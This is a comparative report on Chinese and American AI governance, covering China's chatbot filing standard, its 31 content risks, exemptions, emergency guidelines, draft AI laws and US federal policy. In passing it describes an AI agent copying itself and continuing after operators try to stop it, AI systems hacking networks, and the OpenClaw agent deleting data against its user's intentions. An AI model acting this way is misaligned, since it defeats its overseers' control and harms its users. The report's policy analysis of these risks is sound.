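# Does China disregard AI risk? Chinese and American AI governance compared

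## What is the claim that China ignores AI risk, and how can it be tested?

American politicians, executives and commentators who oppose strict rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that China's government and companies pay little attention to the technology's dangers. They conclude that any restraint on American developers would give China the lead. This argument depends on a factual claim about China, but the people who make it seldom specify which dangers they mean, or whether they are talking about Chinese law, China's leaders or its companies.

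President Donald Trump made the claim in a White House interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which CBS broadcast on 8 November 2026, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* quotes him as saying, "And China has no guardrails, by the way." The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he also said he did not "mind guardrails", but did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

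Douthat objected that Beijing does have guardrails, those of a totalitarian state. According to *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, by the French technology writer Lautier, Trump replied that his own word is strong, but not quite as strong as that of President Xi Jinping, because whatever Xi says is law in China. Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reported that Trump had made the same point in an earlier Fox News interview, saying that China has no guardrails and then that "President Xi is the guardrail."

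These answers change the claim. Trump is describing a lack of restraint on the Chinese state. A ruler whose word is law faces few limits himself, but he can stop a company's product launch in an afternoon, and every Chinese developer knows it. Whether the state restrains its AI developers, and over which dangers, is a separate question, and the one that bears on how America should treat its own developers.

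Trump also thinks the danger is small. When Douthat reminded him that some AI executives speak of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, he replied, in Lautier's account, that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people say. In September he had told a Los Angeles conference by speakerphone that talk of AI taking over was a "hoax", according to Financial Express. ABC7's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported his view that winning the competition would help to deal with the risks. Someone who believes this hardly needs the premise that China ignores AI risk, since he would oppose heavy regulation even if China were very cautious. The premise matters most to people who take the dangers seriously but doubt that America can act on them without falling behind China.

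### How the claim took shape

The claim that China ignores AI risk predates today's chatbots. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many foreign readers saw it as the start of a race. The State Council also called for safety supervision, laws and ethical norms in the plan, but the 2030 target drew most of the attention abroad.

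In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A common reply was that China would not pause. This objection had some force, but it is a prediction about how China would behave under rivalry. It would be just as true if China's leaders were badly frightened of AI but did not trust the Americans to stop, so it does not show whether anyone in Beijing cares about the risk.

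Two months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on military affairs, made an argument about China's attitude. CNAS (2023) compared the AI competition with the nuclear one, recalled Chernobyl, and warned that this would not be the first time Beijing's rush for progress had "invited disaster".

By 2025 the argument had reached the top of the US government. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and in a May interview with Douthat he wondered whether China would pause if America did. In July the White House published its AI strategy under the title *Winning the Race*. The claim has shifted from China's ambition, to a forecast that China would not stop, to Trump's statement that China has no restrictions at all, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

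### The risks in question, and the word *anquan*

Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a new kind of "reasoning model" that uses more computation to work through a problem before answering. Four months later, as Lawfare notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched it. Neither company's model would count as frontier AI today.

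Catastrophic risk is the risk that the misuse or failure of advanced AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage. One route is CBRN misuse, in which someone uses AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, a person with some laboratory training might ask a model why his culture of a dangerous virus keeps dying. Another route is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside computers and continue its task after its operators have tried to stop it. The worry has become more concrete in the United States since AI systems hacked into computer networks in 2026. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that American companies and policymakers increasingly discuss slowing development or creating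 ways to shut powerful systems down.

Content control is a separate category. It covers rules on what an AI system may say, which in China include the state's political limits on speech. In 2025, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also described the government's own efforts. The answers illustrate the kind of behaviour the rules aim to produce, though one question to three models cannot measure how far the control reaches.

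The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", the prevention of accidents and harm, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety), and "security", protection from threats, including political ones, as in *guojia anquan* (national security). A Chinese official who promises "AI *anquan*" may therefore be talking about bioweapons, data theft, criticism of the Communist Party, or several of these at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, chooses between "safety" and "security" only where the context makes the meaning clear. When 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version used both words, promising "AI safety and security".

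The ambiguity can mislead in either direction. Someone who counts Chinese documents on "AI safety" will find many but may learn nothing about CBRN misuse. Readers who always interpret the term as "security", and take that to mean censorship, will dismiss work on the same dangers that American laboratories study.

### Three positions

Those who say that China disregards catastrophic risk mainly cite the state's record and priorities. The think tank CNAS drew on past disasters. Bill Drexel, a fellow there, made a milder claim in November 2023, after Chinese academics had signed a paper on the risks of advanced AI. He said that people in China voice such concerns less often than people in the West. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) reports that the signatures surprised some observers for this reason. The suspicion has lasted,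 and in September 2026 a columnist in Jewish World Review who favours talks with Beijing observed that many people regard China itself as the AI safety threat.

Some of the better evidence for the claim that China disregards AI risk comes from writers who do not share that conclusion. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, judges that frontier AI safety comes second to development and growth in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern while putting innovation first. These findings are about how Beijing ranks its aims, and since safety can rank second and still be a priority, they do not show that Beijing disregards it.

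Brian Tse takes the opposite view in an August 2025 op-ed in Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and argues for international cooperation. He argues that the claim that China does not care about AI safety, and so Americans need not either, is an excuse for "a reckless race to the bottom". He cites a vice-premier's remark at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes, a Politburo study session at which Xi warned of unprecedented risks, and a national emergency plan that lists AI safety beside pandemics. He adds that Chinese regulators require safety assessments before launch and removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that the number of Chinese papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year.

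The papers bear directly on catastrophic risk. The removals show that Chinese regulators enforce their rules, but they don't show what the rules are for.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion from narrower evidence. In his newsletter *Import AI 422*, he described a roughly 100-page assessment in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory examined the safety of some 20 Chinese and Western models. The areas of concern and the results looked much like those of Western researchers, and Clark's headline was that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one laboratory, even a state-backed one. Clark's evidence is also not wholly independent of Tse's camp, because Concordia AI helped the laboratory write its framework for managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers notes.

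Other sources support the same view without relying on a single study. The Carnegie Endowment traces concern among China's elite computer scientists and policy advisers back to about 2020, and by 2024 it saw growing evidence of a significant shift among officials too. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, logogram calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly" and attributes it to people who do not read Chinese. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, complains in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that the focus on chips and competition hides how seriously experts from the two countries still talk to each other. Xiao also presents Beijing as open to dialogue, which is roughly the impression Beijing wants to give foreigners, but it could still be true.

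The China Media Project disputes Clark by name and takes a third view, that China regulates AI heavily but for other risks. A company must file a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, before launch, and the model must meet a standard that lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies behind the 2024 pledge contributed to that standard, so the China Media Project infers that "safety and security" in the pledge probably means political security first. That inference is a little quick, because a company that helps write a censorship standard can also test its models for bioweapons risks. The China Media Project itself grants that some of the 31 risks match international ones and that companies have their own safety benchmarks. It also argues, independently of the pledge, that AI that helps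 an authoritarian government shape public opinion is, on some definitions, a catastrophic risk in itself.

Other observers approve of the same rules. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) suggested that American regulators copy China's narrow laws on known risks while working with industry on the more distant existential ones. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, nobody can prove which AI danger is greatest, so the choice of which to emphasise is strategic, and the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American technology giants indispensable partners in controlling it. By that reasoning, a country that regulates for other risks has made a different choice and is not necessarily careless.

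The three camps contradict each other less than they suppose, because each is describing a different part of the Chinese system. Clark is describing a laboratory, the China Media Project is describing a regulator, and Trump is describing Xi. Scientists in Shanghai could be testing models for help with weapons while the CAC tests them for political loyalty and the leadership remains undecided. There is some testimony that the leadership is undecided from a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who asked people involved in Chinese policy about these issues in September 2025. They said that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought. The speaker considered the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model, the biggest change since then. China has also set up a working group on AI safety standards under the head of the Shanghai laboratory.

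### Five claims in one

A single verdict on whether China ignores AI risk would bury these differences. The claim contains at least five assertions:

1. China does not regulate AI.
2. China's leaders do not recognise catastrophic risk.
3. Chinese developers do not guard against it.
4. No binding Chinese rule addresses it.
5. China would not make, or would not keep, an agreement to limit it.

The easiest version of the claim to check is that China does not regulate AI. Binding rules with a record of enforcement would refute it. Tse and the China Media Project both describe compulsory checks before launch, Tse with approval and the China Media Project with alarm. Because they agree on little else, this is decent evidence that the checks exist.

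It is harder to establish whether China's leaders recognise catastrophic risk. Statements by senior leaders that name mass-casualty misuse or loss of control would be evidence that they do, and money, staff or orders that followed would be stronger evidence. General warnings about "risk" and *anquan* count for little, for the reasons given above. If leaders spoke only of data, jobs and social stability whenever they went into detail, that would be evidence against recognition. However, leaders can be calm about a danger they recognise. According to Business Report, China has generally treated AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to what Trump told Douthat. Counting that attitude as ignoring the danger would mean that Washington ignores it too.

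Evidence about developers comes from what they do before and after a release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, building refusals that hold up when users try to get round them, and delaying a launch because of a bad result. Repeatedly releasing highly capable models without doing any of this would support the claim that they ignore AI risk. A missing report is weaker evidence, because a company may test its models without publishing the results. Lawfare points out that DeepSeek's model had fewer protections against misuse because it was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify it. But its makers may have judged the model too weak to be dangerous, and one would need to know what they tested to tell whether they had made that judgment or were indifferent to the risk.

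The claim about binding rules is easy to confuse with the one about regulation in general. Enforced rules on political speech, however many, would not refute the claim about binding rules. Refuting it requires a legal duty, with a penalty for breach, that names or plainly covers CBRN misuse or loss of control. A voluntary standard would not be enough. Someone could accept everything in the China Media Project's account and still believe this version of the claim.

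Whether China would join and keep an agreement is a prediction, so the evidence can only be indirect. It consists of how China has behaved under earlier agreements, whether it attends talks, and whether each side could detect cheating. No official talks on AI risk took place for more than two years after May 2024, but that alone does not show who was at fault. Concern about catastrophe matters less here than one might expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the decisive choices to come from within each country, out of national and political self-interest. A government indifferent to AI risk might keep an agreement that served its interests, while one that feared the risk might refuse an agreement that preserved its rival's lead. So the old reply to the pause letter, that China would not stop, could turn out right even if every other assertion on the list is wrong.

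### Speeches, documents, laws and conduct

The evidence for and against these assertions varies greatly in how much effort it takes to produce. A speech takes little, and its weight as evidence depends partly on its audience. A vice-premier at Davos is addressing foreign governments and investors, while Xi at a Politburo study session is telling officials what to attend to, and ignoring him could harm their careers. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, shows how much China's statements to foreigners can exceed its work at home. AI Frontiers reported that in its first year CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment thought the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

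A shortage of public warnings from Chinese scientists is also poor evidence, because it may reflect caution about the state more than confidence in AI. Drexel reminded Henshall and Gordon that the Chinese authorities do not welcome petitions, and said he would not be surprised if the academics who signed in 2023 had cleared it with officials first. A warning that does appear may therefore reveal more about official opinion than an American scientist's would.

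Pledges and plans are somewhat better evidence, because they contain promises that outsiders can check. The 17 companies' pledge closely follows the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled those commitments by the following year. Companies elsewhere complied unevenly, so the failure is partly a problem with voluntary pledges in general.

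A law deserves still more weight because it penalizes disobedience, but it is evidence of concern only about the risk it addresses, and only as far as officials enforce it. Conduct is the best evidence, as when a company gives up revenue to delay a risky model. Unfortunately, conduct is also the hardest thing to observe from abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment counts better knowledge of each other's safety practices among the main benefits of US-China talks. Even when conduct is visible, the motive can be unclear. A Chinese developer might train its model to refuse questions about explosives purely to satisfy the CAC, and the refusal would still protect people. An American legislator mostly needs to know about that effect, although the word "ignores" refers to motive.

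Any standard applied to China must also apply to the United States. In August 2024 Californian legislators approved a bill that would have made companies liable if their AI tools caused "severe harm", and the Taipei Times columnist cited it as an example of a state acting where Washington had not. The governor vetoed it days after the column appeared. Anyone who counts that bill as American regulation should also count the Chinese pledges.

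## What does China require of AI developers?

China has no general AI law. The government regulates AI through narrower rules, most of which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written since 2022, and through technical standards that show companies how to comply. Only some of these rules and standards are binding. Most of the references to weapons and loss of control are in the advisory ones, so treating those as binding would overstate how far Chinese law covers catastrophic risk.

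### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng divides Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary standards. Laws from the national legislature, such as the Cybersecurity Law, are at the top. Ministries issue measures under those laws, which also bind companies, even when they are titled "interim". National standards come next. Those coded GB are mandatory, while those coded GB/T are recommended. Frameworks and practice guidelines are not legally binding.

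The CAC issues most of the measures, often jointly with other ministries, and runs the filing system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals more with how businesses use AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan recommends it as the American government's best counterpart for talks on real-world applications and industry standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepares the technical documents, and the State Administration for Market Regulation issues those that are national standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped write the document with the 31 risks.

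### The binding measures

China's AI rules begin with recommendation algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of the rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Rules in force since March 2022 bind companies that use algorithms to choose what internet users in mainland China see in news feeds, short videos, search results or online shops. A company must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain roughly how they work. It may not charge customers unreasonably different prices because of their buying habits, and it must offer a restricted mode for minors. If its algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", the company must also assess the algorithm's security and file the algorithm with the regulator. That phrase, which recurs in later rules, refers to services that could shape what the public thinks or bring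 people together to act.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, voices, music, images or virtual characters, and to the firms that supply the technology. 解 and colleagues describe the authenticity of content as the rules' central concern. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider and technical supplier must both file their algorithms.

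The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main duties. Providers must uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. Those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and make a regulatory filing before release.

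Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), a mandatory GB standard, sets out the technical details. It covers explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels in the file's data, which software can read.

In October 2025, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. This is the only reference to AI risk in national law among the measures discussed here, but it commits the state to a policy and requires nothing specific of developers. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, concluded that the clause introduced no new legal requirements.

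The newest measure governs "anthropomorphic" services such as AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the final text with the draft. The final text covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and explicitly excludes tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft would have required a human to take over when a user talked of suicide. The final text instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, which costs a company much less. Protections for children became stricter. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*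 (2026) adds that providers may not pass users' interaction data to third parties.

Most of the penalties are modest. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a company that breaches certain duties and refuses to correct the problem can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The 2023 measures set no fine of their own. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning and, for serious or continuing breaches, suspend the service. The rules on synthetic media and labelling also rely on penalties in other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan where a breach has especially serious consequences. That is still a small sum for a company such as Alibaba, which would be hurt far more by losing its service.

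### How a chatbot gets through filing

A company that has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess and file the service under the 2023 measures, which give little detail on how to do so. The numerical criteria are in GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the standard in full. The standard is only recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system, and a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

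Before a company collects training data from a website or other source, it must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the data, then filters all of it. To verify the filtering, reviewers inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

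It then builds tools for testing the model, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. The questions must cover the 31 risks in every language and format that the chatbot supports. Each of the 17 risks concerning political values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

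Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the chatbot's answers by hand. They also check its answers to at least 1,000 questions using keywords or classification software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

For another test, the company writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. With samples of 300, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Without this requirement, a company could most easily pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese politics at all.

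Other requirements also apply to the product itself. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the setting is in a menu. The company must have a channel for complaints, staff to monitor the service, and a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal material. It must check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

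The company then submits its application to the CAC through the local office. In February 2026, Beijing's city government said filing there took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Once the chatbot is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number, and reassess the model after an important update. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

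This is a real burden, though it is hard to know how strictly companies comply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### What the 31 risks cover

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions for each |
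|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; harming the national image; promoting terrorism or obscenity; false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; defamation; breaches of privacy | 20 |
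| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine or infrastructure | 20 |

The group on socialist values includes both political offences and risks that most governments worry about, such as promoting terrorism. Two of the seven risks to other people's rights are privacy violations and the misuse of personal information. The list of 31 risks does not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

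Some of the listed risks could still cover a request for help with a weapon. A recipe for nerve gas endangers other people's health, and the group of political risks ends with a catch-all for any other content the law prohibits. A careful company might therefore include such questions in its question bank, but a company could leave them out and still comply.

Even with those questions, the test would be a poor check on catastrophic misuse. It samples a chatbot's answers to prepared questions. A test of dangerous capabilities measures how much the model could help a determined person who has got round its refusals, or what it can do with software tools and many hours to work. The 90% pass mark is also far too low for this purpose. If questions about weapons made up 5% of the sample, a chatbot could give usable instructions every time and still pass, as long as it did well on everything else.

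In a February 2024 version of the requirements, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues cite this passage as a precedent for adding tests of catastrophic risk to the filing process. But TC260 left it out of the requirements and listed risks in the 2025 national standard, which companies now follow.

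### Filing totals and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. The total number of filings at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so companies completed 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Filings also increased during 2026, from 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*) to 133 in September and October.

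According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), these totals do not equal the number of models or companies, because the CAC counts services and separately registers applications that use models already on file. The notices also list only successful registrations, so they do not show how often the CAC rejects a service. The notices do show that the procedure has not stopped the industry from growing.

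There is also evidence of enforcement after launch. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed more than 6 million items of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI applications, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. That is four times the 3,500 products that Tse cited the year before. It is also far more than the number of services on the CAC's registers, so most of the products had probably never gone through filing or registration.

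In February 2026, Merits & Tree also reported that cyberspace regulators were acting against the spread of unlabeled AI-generated falsehoods, and that the market regulator had published five cases of unfair competition involving AI. There is no known case of a company being punished for failing to test whether its model could help with a weapon, which is unsurprising because the filing standard does not require such a test.

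### Research, internal use and other exemptions

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trains a model and experiments on it therefore does not have to file. Neither does a manufacturer that gives a model to its own engineers, or a developer that sells a service only to customers abroad. Zhang and colleagues also cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that counts exemptions for open-source AI among the pillars of China's regulatory system.

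The exemption for internal use makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, since a model used only inside a company will not influence public opinion. But it leaves a serious gap in preventing loss of control. A company could let a very capable AI agent write code, run experiments and manage computers on its internal network for a year before releasing anything. It might lose control of the agent during that year, before it had any duty to file.

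An April 2026 measure from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review the ethics of AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a further review by experts. According to AI Safety in China, the draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. Unlike filing, this requirement applies to research, before there is a product. Its effect depends on details still to come, including standards for assessing risks and for reviewers' skills. A committee could ask for a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, but it could also approve the project after looking mainly at privacy and bias.

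### Does any binding rule demand tests for catastrophic risk?

No binding Chinese measure described in these 2026 sources requires developers to test for CBRN misuse, cyberattack capability or loss of control. The strongest evidence comes from a June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities. They want to show that China already has good foundations for managing AI disasters, yet they find that current measures mainly target content and security harms "rather than catastrophic risk prevention". They add that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, and they recommend adding such tests to the existing system.

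The later measures do not close the gap. The rules on AI companions protect users from emotional harm, and the export controls China introduced in October 2026 concern what leaves the country. In its November notice, the CAC still cites the 2023 measures as the basis for filing.

By contrast, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance without legal force, recognises both weapons and loss of control as risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that tests models, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its voluntary safety benchmark. By September the newsletter's headline was that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents,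 which lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

This guidance could become binding. Chinese regulators have often issued non-binding rules before binding ones, and the chatbot standard began as a technical document. But the weapons passage was cut before the 2025 standard was issued, so not every warning in the guidance may become an obligation.

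Chinese regulators can also act without a specific rule. When companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, the central authorities moved to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete important emails and production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally. Zhang and colleagues report the episode as a small but real example of AI acting against its user's intentions. The response shows that the government can act quickly on a risk it has noticed. But a government that relies on emergency orders will usually act later than one that requires testing, which is meant to find risks before anyone has noticed them.

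### Emergency response and frontier safety policies

China's closest thing to a plan for an AI disaster is a set of non-binding emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services, which TC260 published in September 2025. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies, such as earthquakes and epidemics. In the first phase, prevention and preparedness, a provider makes its plans. During monitoring and early warning, it monitors its model's inputs and outputs, preferably with automatic tools. If something goes wrong, it moves to response and rescue, then recovery, when it reviews how well it handled the incident. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering, and backdoors. The guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

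A provider that followed these guidelines would be better prepared for an attack on its chatbot, but it might not know that its next model could help design a virus. To fill this gap, Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies. In these policies, developers say in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what they will do if a model crosses it. For example, a developer might promise that if a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer will withhold it until the model has stronger safeguards.

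To file a model at present, a company has to show that its data and monitoring arrangements comply and that the model passes the content tests. The proposal would add to the filing a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities, and tests for catastrophic risk. Regulators could use an existing suite of tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They could let developers set their own thresholds or prescribe the safeguards themselves.

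This idea is attractive because it needs no new institution. The CAC already receives documents and test results from the companies, and its power to refuse a filing would give the requirement some force. Zhang and colleagues also argue that voluntary promises are too weak. They cite Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

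They acknowledge that such policies work best against risks that developers can foresee and measure, and that companies auditing themselves may hide bad results. Using the filing system is also difficult because filing comes just before public release. A test at that point can stop a dangerous chatbot from reaching the public, but it comes too late for a model that has already done damage inside the company, and it misses a model that the company never releases. To deal with loss of control, regulators would have to attach the duty to training or internal use, as the ethics-review measures do, and not only to release.

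### The unfinished AI law

A general AI law could create such a duty. The State Council included AI legislation in its plans for 2023 and 2024, and legal scholars began to publish their own drafts. These drafts have no official standing, though some of the scholars advise the government.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced an expert draft of an AI law in 2023. It would require providers to assess their models' risks before and during deployment, and to manage those risks through a safety system set up in advance. Zhang and colleagues see this requirement as a possible legal basis for frontier safety policies. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have written another draft. In 2025, AI Safety in China reported that an updated expert draft had added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews. This protection would be especially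 useful for risks inside a company, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of them.

A group at Nanjing University published a third proposal in April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the other two, because it states principles and leaves the details to later regulations. It would prohibit uses of AI that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors or carry out unlawful mass surveillance. It would treat other uses as high-risk, including those that affect life and safety or critical infrastructure. It would also restrict how the state uses AI. A ban on using AI for terrorism would not by itself require developers to check whether their models could help terrorists, so much would depend on the later regulations.

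Chinese experts disagree about whether the country should have a general AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a single statute would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the drafting groups, has taken a middle position. In essays that AI Safety in China summarised, she argued that the legislature's approach was evolving and had not stalled, and that the legislature could add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law, without rushing to pass a separate AI law.

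The government has since shown more interest in a separate law. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster progress on it, according to Merits & Tree. The press was still reporting on new expert drafts in October.

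## What does the United States require, and how do the two systems compare?

The United States has no general AI law either. Federal policy on frontier AI consists mainly of voluntary agreements with companies and executive orders, which a new president can cancel in a day. A handful of states impose the binding duties on developers. In June 2026, however, a federal order that did not rely on any AI law led a company to switch off its best model worldwide.

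### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

The closest thing to a federal requirement for frontier developers was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. Companies did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which signalled a lighter approach to regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

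The AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs federal agencies but imposes no duties on developers. It gives a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI leads assessments related to national security, and that regulators are to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law.

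CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its main work is still evaluating models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

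No law requires companies to take part, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis. CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

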